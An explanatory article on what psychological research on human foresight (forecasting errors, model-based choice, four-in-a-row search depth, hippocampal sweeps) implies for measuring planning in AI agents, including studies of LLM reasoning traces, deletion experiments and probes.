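# What research on human foresight implies for evaluating planning in AI agents

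## How people imagine the future and how AI planning is measured

Prospection is the mental representation of possible futures. It includes picturing next week's dinner with a friend, guessing whether it will rain, and working out how to pay off a debt. Psychologists have studied prospection intensively since the early 2000s. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has mostly dealt with one part of it, planning, which here means choosing an action by working out what each alternative would lead to. Companies now sell AI systems that carry out long jobs with little supervision, and evaluators want to know how well those systems plan. Psychologists have faced a similar question about people for decades, and some of their distinctions and methods may help.

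### Four modes of thinking about the future

In *Toward a Taxonomy of Future Thinking*, Szpunar, Spreng and Schacter (2016) divide prospection into four modes, a scheme they first published in 2014. Simulation is constructing a detailed mental representation of the future. Prediction is estimating how likely an outcome is, or how one will react to it. Intention is setting a goal, and planning is identifying and ordering the steps toward a goal.

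Suppose a woman is arranging to visit her brother in Lisbon. She simulates when she pictures him waiting in the arrivals hall and the two of them dragging her suitcase uphill. She predicts when she estimates a one-in-five chance that her flight will be delayed and expects to arrive tired but glad. She forms an intention when she decides to go in the second week of May. She plans when she works out that she must ask for leave before she pays for anything, and that she should book the flight before the room because her arrival time determines which nights she needs.

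Each mode can also concern anything from specific events in a person's own life, which psychologists call episodic, to general states of the world, which they call semantic. Imagining specific personal events is called episodic future thinking. The traveler's picture of the arrivals hall is episodic, while her estimate of how crowded Lisbon gets in May is semantic, as is a transport authority's plan for a new line to the airport. Some thoughts fall in between. For example, she may imagine becoming a person who sees her brother more often, which concerns her own life but no particular day. Szpunar and colleagues therefore treat the distinction as a continuum.

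Evidence from brain damage gives the continuum some support. Szpunar and colleagues describe a patient with amnesia who could not reliably say what he might do in the future but could think about problems facing the world, such as global warming. Another patient showed the reverse pattern after surgeons removed part of his left temporal lobe. These are single cases, and the two abilities are not always fully separate. Other patients with memory damage could name problems the world might face but had trouble elaborating on them.

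The division into four modes brings together lines of research that had mostly run separately, and it was meant to raise questions about how the modes interact. When people in one study described how they had approached a mock shopping task, their accounts of planning included simulation, prediction and forming intentions. Yet Szpunar and colleagues wrote in 2016 that almost nothing was known about whether the predicted likelihood of an event affects the quality of people's plans. *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* notes that they expected the taxonomy to need revision. The taxonomy still helps avoid treating foresight as one ability, since a system could estimate the probability of flight delays accurately and then book a connection that any delay would cause the traveler to miss.

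### Four faults in imagined futures

People can know exactly what will happen to them and still be wrong about how they will feel. In *Prospection*, Gilbert and Wilson (2007) explain that people predict their feelings by imagining an event and using their present reaction, or "prefeeling", as a guide. This works only if the imagined event affects their mood as the real one will, and if everything else affecting their mood is the same at both times. Gilbert and Wilson list four faults that each violate one of these conditions.

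Imagined futures are *unrepresentative* when people build them from memorable cases instead of typical ones. In *The least likely of times*, Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson (2005) asked some participants to recall any instance of an event and others to recall an atypical one, and the two groups recalled equally atypical instances. According to Jarrett (2005), in *Overestimating the impact of future events*, some of the participants were commuters at a railway station. Commuters asked to recall any time they had missed a train remembered an experience as unpleasant as the ones recalled by commuters asked for their worst. Only those asked for any instance then made extreme forecasts of how they would feel the next time they missed a train. The others apparently knew their example was extreme and allowed for it.

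Imagined futures are *essentialized* when they include the features that define an event but leave out the incidental ones, as when a couple imagines the joys of parenthood without the diapers or the working day after a sleepless night. Imagined futures are *abbreviated* when they cover only an event's opening moments, as when someone imagines the pleasure of a promotion but not the extra work that follows. These omissions may contribute to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

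The fourth fault is that imagined futures are *decontextualized*, meaning that people imagine an event in one set of circumstances and live through it in another. Hungry people expect to enjoy spaghetti for breakfast the next day. The context also includes whatever else is happening in a person's life. In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) asked 88 football fans at two Virginia universities to predict their happiness after an upcoming match between their teams. About half first estimated how many hours they would spend on ten everyday activities on a day soon after the match, and they predicted smaller effects on their happiness over the three days after the match than the other fans did. This first study recorded only forecasts, so it cannot show that the exercise made anyone more accurate. But across the first three studies, fans who did the exercise were less likely to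 overpredict how long the result would affect them.

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, compared forecasts with experience in an experiment that bears on the abbreviated kind of error. They taught 64 Harvard students to print black-and-white photographs. Each student made two prints, rated on a 17-point scale how much they preferred one to the other, and gave one away. Some students had a few days to swap the print they had kept for the other one, while for the rest the choice was final. One set of students then predicted how they would feel about the prints four days later, and another set reported their feelings after two or three days.

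Gilbert and Ebert analyzed data from 55 students. The forecasters expected the chance to swap to make no difference, but students whose choice was final grew fonder of the print they had kept than students who could still change their minds did (p = .03, effect size r = .45). Only one student who had the option to swap used it. Gilbert and Ebert argue that people find ways to like what they cannot change, but do not foresee this. Someone who pictures the first moment with the print leaves that process out.

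Only about two dozen students reported actual feelings. They had also known before choosing whether the choice was final, so those who could not change their minds may just have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert addressed the second problem with another experiment, in which 60 students picked an art poster and learned only afterward whether they could exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, liking had risen among students who could not exchange the poster (p = .04) but not among those who could (p = .76). Forecasters again expected no difference. The test of the difference between the two groups gave p = .05, so the finding rests on two small samples with results in the same direction.

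There is no agreement on whether AI systems have feelings, so a forecast of those feelings can't be checked against an agreed outcome. The photograph result has no direct counterpart in AI, because the students failed to foresee a change in how much they liked the photographs. However, an AI system can make the same kind of error when it forecasts a fact about the world.

The unrepresentative fault applies most easily to language models. A model could base its predictions on cases prominent in its training text, and an evaluator could detect this by comparing its stated probabilities with how often the events occur. An essentialized plan would omit a dull but necessary step. *PLANET* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of planning tests, offers some evidence consistent with this. It reports that language models proposed reasonable itineraries for simple trips but often broke some constraint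 on complicated ones. Omission is one possible cause, although an arithmetic error could produce the same failure. An abbreviated prediction would stop when the plane lands and miss that the last bus into town has gone.

The decontextualized fault applies less closely to AI agents, because in people it often comes from a bodily state such as hunger. The nearest equivalent is probably a plan based on an out-of-date observation. Cao, Men and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Planning*, distinguish open-loop planning, which fixes the whole sequence of actions from the starting state, from closed-loop planning, which selects each action based on the states observed so far. An open-loop plan can fail when something changes that the planner did not predict, such as a fare that rises between the search and the purchase.

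### Agents, world models and search trees

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to a prompt. An LLM agent is an LLM that uses tools, such as a web browser or a calendar, over many steps to reach a goal. An agent booking the Lisbon trip would search for flights, read the results, fill in a form and check the confirmation. The model often writes out its working as it goes, and this text is called its reasoning trace. A trace may list several flights and the consequences of each, which looks like planning, but a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether those consequences affected the choice.

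Computer scientists define a planning problem exactly. Cao and colleagues' definition has five parts: a set of possible states S, a set of actions A, a rule T that gives the state resulting from each action in each state, a starting state, and a set of goal states. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal state. For the trip, a state would record what the agent has booked and how much money is left, and "book the evening flight" would be an action. A world model is a system that serves as T by predicting which state follows an action. Where the outcome is uncertain, it gives a probability for each possible next state, which Li and colleagues write as p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). A world model can be a separate program, or the language model can make the predictions itself.

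A planner with a world model can search through possible futures, which form a tree. The present state is the root, each available action is a branch, and each branch ends in a new state with branches of its own. If there are K options at every step, each step multiplies the number of sequences by K, so N steps give K to the power N sequences. Five options over three steps make 125 sequences. Over ten steps they make 9,765,625, which a computer checking a thousand a second would finish in under three hours. Over twenty steps, the same computer would need about 3,000 years.

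No planner can check every branch of a tree that size, so people and machines both take shortcuts. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a February 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes several. People prune, dropping a branch that looks bad early on. One proposed method searches a few steps ahead and then relies on habit, using values learned from past experience to judge the states it has reached. Monte Carlo tree search, a method from AI, simulates many possible sequences and averages the results, dividing its effort between promising branches and less explored ones.

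In the psychological taxonomy of Szpunar and colleagues, a person who writes an ordered list of steps toward a goal has planned. Kuperwajs and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the planner to simulate the consequences of possible courses of action and select the best. An agent that produces a sensible to-do list meets the first definition but may not meet the second.

### Inferring planning from choices

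Planning in the strict sense cannot be seen. Some experiments try to trace its steps directly, but according to Kuperwajs and colleagues the main method is to fit computational models to behavior. Researchers turn each rival account of how a person might decide into a program with a few adjustable settings, then compare how well the programs predict the person's choices. Estimates of how many moves ahead people look in a board game come from this method.

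The best-known example is the two-step task. A participant chooses between two symbols, each of which usually leads to its own pair of further options and occasionally to the other symbol's pair. A second choice, from that pair, may then earn money. The rare transitions make the task informative because they distinguish two strategies. For example, a commuter might have a choice of two trains, a red one that usually goes north and a blue one that usually goes south. One morning the red train is diverted south, where the commuter finds an excellent café. A commuter who repeats whatever worked last time will take the red train again, while one who consults a mental map will take the blue train because it is more likely to go south. Researchers call the first strategy model-free and the second model-based.

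People in the original study used a mixture of model-based and model-free strategies. Kuperwajs and colleagues explain that later work has made this result harder to interpret. Some researchers have shown that a more sophisticated model-free learner could produce choices that look model-based. Others have argued that a person who plans with a mistaken idea of the task could appear not to plan at all. Model fitting compares only the accounts that researchers have specified, so a good fit does not rule out an account that nobody tried.

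Psychologists have not always measured how people plan. In the Tower of London test, which clinicians have given to patients with frontal lobe damage, the patient rearranges beads on pegs to match a target pattern. The usual measure is the number of moves the patient takes, which describes the result of planning but gives little information about how the patient arrived at it.

### Scoring AI agents by results

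Most tests of AI planning work like the Tower of London. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and the usual score is the share of tasks a system completes. Li and colleagues sort planning benchmarks into seven groups, including household tasks, web navigation, scheduling, and games and puzzles. One of the oldest settings is Blocksworld, in which the planner moves blocks one at a time to build a given arrangement. TravelPlanner has 1,225 travel requests, which an agent must turn into full itineraries that respect dates and budgets. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. An early agent built on GPT-4, a model long since replaced, completed 14 percent of the WebArena tasks, while people completed 78 percent.

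The PlanBench benchmark goes a little further by testing several skills separately, such as producing a plan, checking a given plan and replanning. It also includes versions of its problems in which misleading words replace the names of objects and actions. The structure of each problem stays the same, so a system that works from the structure should do equally well on both versions. A lower score on the reworded version suggests that the system was relying on familiar wording.

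The research organization METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI models, uses a different measure, the time horizon. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to that decline. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the agent may finish much sooner.

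A time horizon is useful for judging how much work an agent can take over, but it does not measure planning depth, which is how many steps ahead a planner looks. A four-hour programming job may consist of many small repairs that an agent can choose one at a time by reading the latest error message, whereas a chess puzzle that takes a person five minutes may require looking six moves ahead. Two agents can also have the same time horizon even if one plans well but uses its tools clumsily and the other does the opposite.

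Agents that choose in different ways can still get the same perfect score, as a small version of the Lisbon trip shows. The budget is €210. A morning flight costs €120 and an evening flight €90. A room in town costs €80 and a room by the airport €130. One agent makes myopic choices, meaning that it compares only the immediate result of each option. It always takes the cheapest option, so it books the evening flight and then the room in town, for €170. The other agent adds up all four combinations before booking anything, finds that €170 is the lowest total, and makes the same bookings. On a benchmark made up of trips like this one, both agents score 100 percent.

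Now suppose the evening flight lands after the last bus into town has left, so a traveler on it has to take the airport room, which brings the total to €220. The myopic agent still books the evening flight because it is cheaper, and goes over budget. The searching agent books the morning flight and the room in town for €200. If ten trips in a hundred were like this, the agents would score 90 and 100 percent, which could look like a small difference in general reliability. The first booking on those ten trips is much more informative than the scores, because the two ways of deciding lead to different choices there, as with the diverted train.

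## Search depth: people and language models playing four-in-a-row

Board games have many choices like the one between the morning and evening flights, where the option that looks best now turns out worse a step or two later. Two studies have used four-in-a-row to estimate how far ahead players look, one with people and one with LLMs. Two players take turns placing a piece on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four pieces in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line wins. A player may use any empty square, unlike in Connect Four, where each piece drops to the lowest empty square in its column.

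Four-in-a-row has simple rules but about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, too many for any player to check. It probably also appears online much less often than chess, so it is harder for an LLM to play from memory.

### Inferring depth from people's moves

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) estimated how far ahead people look by writing a program that chooses moves roughly as a person might and fitting it to each player's moves.

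The program first gives a position a quick score. It counts patterns such as two or three pieces in a line with room to become four, gives each pattern a weight, adds a bonus for pieces near the center, and subtracts the opponent's total. It then searches by repeatedly taking the most promising line of play found so far, adding the possible next moves, dropping those that score badly, and updating the scores of earlier positions. To make human-like mistakes, it leaves out some patterns at random and adds noise to its scores. Planning depth is the number of moves in the line of play that the program finally rates best for both sides. Each move by either player counts as one, and game researchers call it a ply.

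Forty people played against each other in the first experiment. The program predicted 40.8 percent of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it, far more than random guessing among the empty squares would. It needed its tree search to predict well. In a separate experiment with ten players, the squares that the program visited in its search also resembled those that the players looked at (a correlation of .54). Its search predicted how long people took over a move, though less closely (.35).

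Another 30 people played over five sessions, and their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session. They also played faster in later sessions, so the extra depth did not come from thinking longer. Estimated depth rose similarly among 1,000 users of a mobile app over 100 games each. These results bear on an old dispute over whether expertise comes mostly from recognizing patterns or from searching ahead (Gobet and Waters, 2023, *Searching for answers*).

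Over the five sessions, players gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. In a further experiment, they limited 30 people to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, people searched deeper but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit. Deeper search seems to help, but lapses of attention can cancel the benefit.

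### Reading search trees from reasoning traces

Researchers can read at least some of an LLM's search directly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, held a tournament with 27 entrants. These were 24 LLMs, three of which entered twice, at different levels of reasoning effort. Every pair of entrants played four games, for a total of 1,404. The developers of 13 entrants release only summaries of the reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 full traces over 1,092 games.

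On each turn, the LLM received the rules and the current board as text and wrote out its reasoning before giving a move. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 turn each trace into a search tree. Suppose a trace lists row 2, column 4 as a possible move, with two possible replies by the opponent, and row 0, column 3 as another, with no replies. The tree has two branches, and the first splits in two. The tree's breadth, the number of first moves considered, is two. Its depth, the length of the longest line, is two plies (one move by each player).

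A human annotator transcribed 140 traces by hand to check GPT-5's work. The two transcriptions had the same maximum depth in 98.6 percent of traces and matched on the entire tree in 75 percent. When they differed, it was typically by a single move. The depth figures therefore describe what the LLMs wrote fairly reliably.

The maximum depth that the LLMs wrote out, averaged over turns, ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies depending on the LLM, with a mean of 1.78. Van Opheusden and colleagues had used a program to infer a depth of between 4 and 6 plies for people playing the same game. An average below two means that on many turns the LLM listed moves without naming a reply to any of them.

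LLMs that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight LLM from OpenAI, searched more and won more at high reasoning effort than at medium. Nothing else about it differed, which suggests that the extra search caused the extra wins. To see which kind of search mattered, Chen and colleagues entered breadth and depth into one regression. Breadth predicted the win rate (coefficient 0.075, p = .0025) and depth did not (−0.015, p = .82). The result for breadth is more secure than the result for depth, because with only 14 LLMs, and with breadth and depth rising together, a modest benefit from depth could easily have gone undetected.

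### Depth written and depth used

Depth written is how far ahead a trace goes, and depth used is how much of that lookahead affects the choice. Some research has measured only depth written. For example, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Play Ô Ăn Quan?*, had three Llama models play a Vietnamese board game and defined planning depth as the number of steps an LLM generated per move. The largest model sometimes generated more than 250 steps, but the games ran to 25 rounds, so most of those steps cannot have been successive future turns. The middle-sized model generated fewer steps but played the largest nearly evenly, winning 38 percent of their games and drawing 22 percent.

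Written lookahead can also be wrong. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reproduces the reasoning of an LLM playing tic-tac-toe. In one position, only two squares are empty, and the player to move will lose whichever it takes. The LLM nevertheless writes out a plan to force a win, in which the opponent has to block on a square that already holds a piece. Its move counts as optimal only because both available moves lose.

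To estimate the depth the LLM used to choose a move, Chen and colleagues tested which way of combining the scores in a tree best predicted that move. They scored positions by counting patterns, much as van Opheusden and colleagues had, and compared several models of how the LLM chose.

Suppose an LLM considers two moves in its trace. Move A leads to a position worth 5 to the LLM, but the opponent's best reply lowers its value to −3. Move B leads to a position worth 2, and the best reply lowers its value to 1.

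- The **myopic model** looks only at the position right after the LLM's own move. It compares 5 with 2 and picks A.
- The **full-tree model** looks at the end of each line and assumes that both sides play their best. It compares −3 with 1 and picks B.
- The **discount model** mixes the two, giving a weight γ between 0 and 1 to what comes later. A is worth 5(1 − γ) − 3γ, or 5 − 8γ. B is worth 2(1 − γ) + γ, or 2 − γ. The two are equal when γ = 3/7, about 0.43. Below that the model picks A, and above it B.

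For a longer line of moves, the full-tree model works backward from the end, taking the highest score on the LLM's turns and the lowest on the opponent's. The discount model does the same but mixes in the immediate score at each step.

Each model assigns every possible move a probability proportional to e raised to the power of the move's value. In this example, the myopic model gives A a 95 percent chance and the full-tree model gives it 2 percent. If the LLM plays A, that is evidence for the myopic model over the full-tree model. A single move is weak evidence, but the researchers had thousands of moves.

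The myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model for all 13 LLMs with enough usable data. On turns where exactly one of the two was right, the myopic model was right 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. When Chen and colleagues fitted the discount model, γ was close to zero for every LLM. In van Opheusden and colleagues' data on people, however, tree search predicted moves better than the myopic model.

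The trees were relevant to the LLMs' choices. A fourth model, which ignored the trace and scored every legal move, predicted those choices less accurately than the models that used the list of moves the LLM had considered. This information improved predictions most for LLMs that considered only a few moves, so much of those LLMs' decision depended on which moves they considered.

A myopic player can still account for the opponent's threats. If its move leaves the opponent with three in a line and the fourth square open, it can score that position lower without writing out the opponent's reply. The LLMs whose moves showed more concern for the opponent's threats won more often. Some apparent foresight in this game may therefore come from reading the current board carefully.

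The result depends partly on the scoring function, which came from research on people. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general function that did not assume which patterns matter. The myopic model still predicted better than the full-tree model for every LLM, but γ was now zero for only 10 of the 13. For the other three it was 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44, and a player with a γ of 0.44 would narrowly choose B in the example above. A few LLMs may therefore have made some use of deeper moves.

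The full-tree model may also be biased when an LLM explores some moves more deeply than others. Suppose an LLM favors move A and follows it as far as the opponent's reply, but mentions move B without following it up. The full-tree model scores A after the opponent has added a piece and B before, so A tends to score worse just because the LLM explored it further. If LLMs explore the moves they favor most deeply, the full-tree model will mispredict their choices even when they do use what they find. Chen and colleagues tested whether their method can tell the two models apart by simulating choices from each. For 12 of the 13 LLMs, the method correctly identified which model had generated the choices, whichever one it was. The LLMs may still choose in a way that neither model describes.

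### Deleting parts of the trace

A trace might also have no effect on the move, if the LLM chooses the move before writing the trace. To test this, Chen and colleagues edited the traces of three LLMs and had each LLM choose again. Claude Opus 4.7, an LLM from Anthropic, labeled every paragraph with its role, the candidate move it concerned and any future moves it simulated. The researchers always deleted the paragraphs announcing the final decision, since the LLM could have copied its answer from them. Deleting only those changed the move on at most 2.1 percent of turns.

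They then deleted everything about the chosen move and later restored parts of it. For comparison, they did the same to the largest branch about another move. The LLM had to answer almost immediately, so it could not redo the reasoning. The table gives the percentage of turns on which the move changed, for the three LLMs in order.

| What the researchers did to the branch | Branch about the chosen move | Largest branch about another move |
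|---|---|---|
| Deleted all of it | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| Restored only the first-step paragraphs | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
| Restored deeper paragraphs as well | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

The traces affect the moves. Deleting the text about the chosen move often changed the decision, while deleting a comparable amount about another move almost never did. But the LLMs kept their original move on 40 to 68 percent of turns even after the whole branch about it was deleted, perhaps because the opening paragraphs, where the LLMs scan the board for threats, already indicated the right square.

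Restoring the first-step paragraphs brought the LLMs back to their original move nearly every time, and adding the deeper paragraphs raised that rate by at most 2.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that deep lookahead has a negligible effect on the choice of move. But they count a paragraph as first-step if it simulates no move beyond the LLM's own next one. "So the corner square looks strongest" would qualify, even if the LLM had reached that conclusion by working through three replies in paragraphs the researchers had deleted.

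The deletion experiment shows that the LLMs did not need to reread their deep lookahead when choosing a move, but it cannot show that the lookahead had no influence on the verdicts, which were left in place. Similarly, a traveler might work out on paper that the evening flight misses the last bus, and write "take the morning flight" at the bottom. If someone tore off the workings and handed back only the last line, the traveler would still book the morning flight, even though the workings led to that choice. A stricter test would delete the verdicts too, or insert a winning reply for the opponent deep in a line and let the LLM continue reasoning from there.

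The model fits do not have this weakness. If deep search had shaped the verdicts, the full-tree model should have predicted the moves better than it did, unless the scoring function or the uneven trees distorted its predictions. The two experiments have different possible flaws but their results agree, so these LLMs probably made little use of their deeper lookahead. It is much less certain that they made no use of it.

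### Whether the human and LLM figures are comparable

The contrast between 1.78 plies and 4 to 6 is weaker than it looks, because the two numbers measure different things. The human figure is the length of a line of play inside a program fitted to people's moves, while the LLM figure is the longest line that appears in a text. Chen and colleagues list this difference among their study's limitations.

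Van Opheusden and colleagues have doubts about the size of the human figure, which contradicts what players told them informally and is higher than earlier studies had found. Their program stops searching at random points, so it often continues after its decision has settled, whereas people tend to stop when further thought is unlikely to change their minds. When the researchers added a rule for stopping early, the estimates fell. They also note that the program plans the first few moves concretely and the later ones only loosely. The finding that depth grows with practice held across a range of stopping rules and is much better supported than any particular number of plies.

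The LLM figure could also be too low. A person can see that a square is dangerous without putting the opponent's reply into words, and an LLM may likewise work out consequences inside the network that never appear in its text. Detecting this requires evidence from the network's internal activity, but *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* examined such activity and also reports a short horizon.

Researchers could measure search depth in people and LLMs the same way. They could ask people to think aloud while they play and extract trees from the transcripts as Chen and colleagues did from the traces. They could also fit van Opheusden and colleagues' program to the LLMs' moves alone. If people still searched several plies deeper on both measures, the contrast would be much more convincing.

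The trace analysis excludes GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, which all played in the tournament, because their full reasoning was not available. These five were among the strongest LLMs of 2025, and the best of December 2026 are stronger still. The myopic result therefore applies to 13 LLMs of that period with readable traces, playing one game, and is weak evidence about how a current agent plans a software project.

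### When looking only a step ahead makes sense

People also search very little when a game is new to them. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all of them unfamiliar. The games resembled tic-tac-toe but varied in board size and rules. In some, completing a line loses the game.

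Collins and colleagues built a model of someone new to a game, the "Intuitive Gamer", that looks at most one step ahead. It scores each move by how far the move advances the player's own line and how much it blocks the opponent's, then chooses with some randomness. They compared it with an "Expert Gamer", which searches about five plies deep and scores positions in a more sophisticated way, and with a player that moves at random.

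In a version of the paper posted in 2025, Collins and colleagues report on 302 people who played 40 of the new games and tic-tac-toe, with no one playing the same game twice. Across 9,892 moves, the Intuitive Gamer best explained people's play in 37 of the 41 games. Deeper models did about as well toward the end of a game, when fewer squares remain and looking ahead is easier. The Expert Gamer differs from the Intuitive Gamer in scoring as well as depth, so this comparison alone cannot show that depth made the difference.

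In another experiment, Collins and colleagues showed 238 people the rules and an empty board and asked how likely each player was to win. The Intuitive Gamer, by simulating about six games against itself, accounted for 81 percent of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 65 percent for the Expert Gamer. Changing only the depth of the search made the match worse. People's answers were also fairly accurate. In the 78 games for which the researchers could calculate the correct result, that result accounted for 62 percent of the variation in people's answers. The one-step Intuitive Gamer runs about 700 times faster than the five-ply Expert Gamer, so a newcomer who thinks this way can judge a game reasonably well with very little effort.

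The LLMs in Chen and colleagues' tournament were given only the rules and the current board each turn and carried nothing over from earlier games. In that respect they were more like the newcomers than the people who had practiced for five sessions. An average search depth of 1.78 plies is not especially shallow compared with that of a newcomer who looks one step ahead.

It also makes the human estimates harder to reconcile. Van Opheusden and colleagues' estimate of 4 to 6 plies covers people in their first session of a very similar game. A few games of practice may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from the models that the two research groups fitted. An evaluator who wants a human baseline for planning depth should therefore specify how experienced the people were and how the researchers inferred their depth.

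People also plan less when their surroundings are unpredictable. In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 300 people, 100 in each. Players moved down a triangle of treasure chests, going left or right at each step and collecting the points shown on the chests. In one experiment, some of the chests carried meaningless labels. In another, the chests further down could change value after every step. In the third, the computer sometimes reversed the player's choice. Players always knew how likely these disruptions were.

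The less predictable the game, the less time people spent thinking before their first move. The fitted slopes imply that thinking time fell by between a third and a half from the most predictable version to the least. This is sensible, since in the least predictable version the labels or the choices meant nothing and planning could not help.

But people who think for less time do not necessarily look fewer steps ahead. The models that best predicted people's choices kept depth the same at every level of unpredictability. In these models, people responded less strongly to differences in value when the game was less predictable, so a player would more often go right even when left looked three points better. An earlier version of the study, *Human planning in stochastic environments*, had reported that estimated depth fell. In a different, fast-paced task described by Kuperwajs and colleagues,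 people preferred to reduce depth and keep their precision. Lei and colleagues therefore give good evidence that people put less effort into planning when the future is unpredictable, but not that they search less deeply.

Four-in-a-row has no such randomness, but an LLM may add its own by losing track of the board. If it misplaced a piece on one simulated move in ten, its imagined position would be correct only 66 percent of the time after four moves, so it should give the fourth move less weight. Chen and colleagues suggest such errors as one possible reason for the myopia they found. They also suggest that LLMs may be unable to carry values back through a long text, or may have learned to judge moves by obvious threats instead.

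The comparison with people is imperfect here, because people save effort by skipping the deeper search, while the LLMs wrote it out and then apparently made little use of it. Chen and colleagues note that LLMs are under no pressure to drop reasoning that does not inform their decisions.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving an LLM a tool that displays the correct board after every move it simulates. If its choices then began to depend on positions three or four plies ahead, the cause was probably unreliable simulation. If it still chose based on the first move, the cause was more likely how it combines what it finds.

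## Signs of lookahead inside brains and language models

To find lookahead that never appears in words, some researchers examine brain activity and the internal activity of LLMs.

### Sweeps in rats and replay in people

The hippocampus, a brain area important for memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when the animal is in a particular spot. By recording many of these cells at once, researchers can tell which spot the cells represent at each moment, and it is usually close to the rat's actual position. But when a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, the represented position runs ahead of it along the possible paths, in what researchers call sweeps, as Kuperwajs and colleagues describe. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that the activity alternated constantly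 between two upcoming paths at 8 cycles per second.

When a rat's theta sweeps alternate between the paths at a fork, the rat may be scanning routinely rather than considering each path in turn. *Left-right-alternating theta sweeps in the entorhinal-hippocampal spatial map* (Vollan, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) describes this left-right alternation. According to *Attention-like regulation of theta sweeps in the brain’s spatial navigation circuit* (Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues, 2026), it helps a rat cover the space around it evenly while exploring. At a fork, such scanning would take in both paths even if the rat had already decided. Some sweeps are more selective. The Transmitter's *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* quotes the neuroscientist Neil Burgess as saying that sweeps go wherever a rat is thinking about going. However, both kinds of sweep continue during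 REM sleep, when the rat has no path to choose.

Activity in the hippocampus predicts later choices. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that the routes in sweeps closely match where rats go next. In *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* (Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues, 2022), activity in the last five seconds before a rat entered an arena predicted its destination and route. *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task* predicted whether mice would turn left or right from activity while they waited at the start, and suggests that the hippocampus computes the coming route. But the activity would also predict the turn if the mouse had already decided and the hippocampus merely reflected the decision. Neuroscience News reports in *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and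 possible future paths* that the alternation Kay and colleagues recorded grew stronger near the fork but did not appear to control directly which path the rats took. To find out whether sweeps affect choices, researchers would have to disrupt them at the fork and see whether the rats chose differently.

Researchers can detect similar sequences in people using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the faint magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a fast process, with lags of 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps, and a slower one that takes about 800 milliseconds per step and is probably closer to what planning feels like.

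The evidence for the slower process comes from Vikbladh and colleagues (2024), in *Consolidation of Sequential Planning*. They used people's choices and reaction times to identify when they were planning step by step, and linked this planning to signs of simulation in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus. A week later, people planned this way more, and the signs of simulation in the prefrontal cortex were stronger. These links between simulation and behavior are correlations, and it is unknown whether the fast and slow processes have different functions.

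### Probes and interventions

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for plans in these activations in two main ways.

A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict some fact from a model's activations. For the agent booking a trip to Lisbon, researchers could record its activations just before it books a flight, on thousands of trips, and train a probe to predict whether the evening flight arrives after the last bus. If the probe succeeds on new trips, the information is decodable, meaning it can be read from the activations.

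In an intervention, researchers change the activations and measure the effect on the output. They could make the activations resemble those from a trip on which the bus is still running. If the agent then booked the evening flight, this would be evidence that the information about the bus affects its choice. Chen and colleagues also intervened, but on the written trace, by deleting reasoning text.

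A probe can succeed even if the agent doesn't use lookahead to choose its actions. If the flight and bus times are both in the prompt, the activations may contain little more than a copy of them, and the probe may have learned to compare them itself. The agent may also represent the missed bus without using that information.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used interventions to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that correspond to recognizable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Because an LLM produces one token at a time, it could instead have written most of the line before choosing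 a rhyme.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model tended to end on other rhymes, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words leading up to the rhyme changed too. The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model completed a random sample of 25 poems, and it ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. In the carrot couplet, steering toward "green" worked only at the line break.

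The 70 percent figure measures how often the model followed a plan that the researchers had inserted, not how often it plans on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

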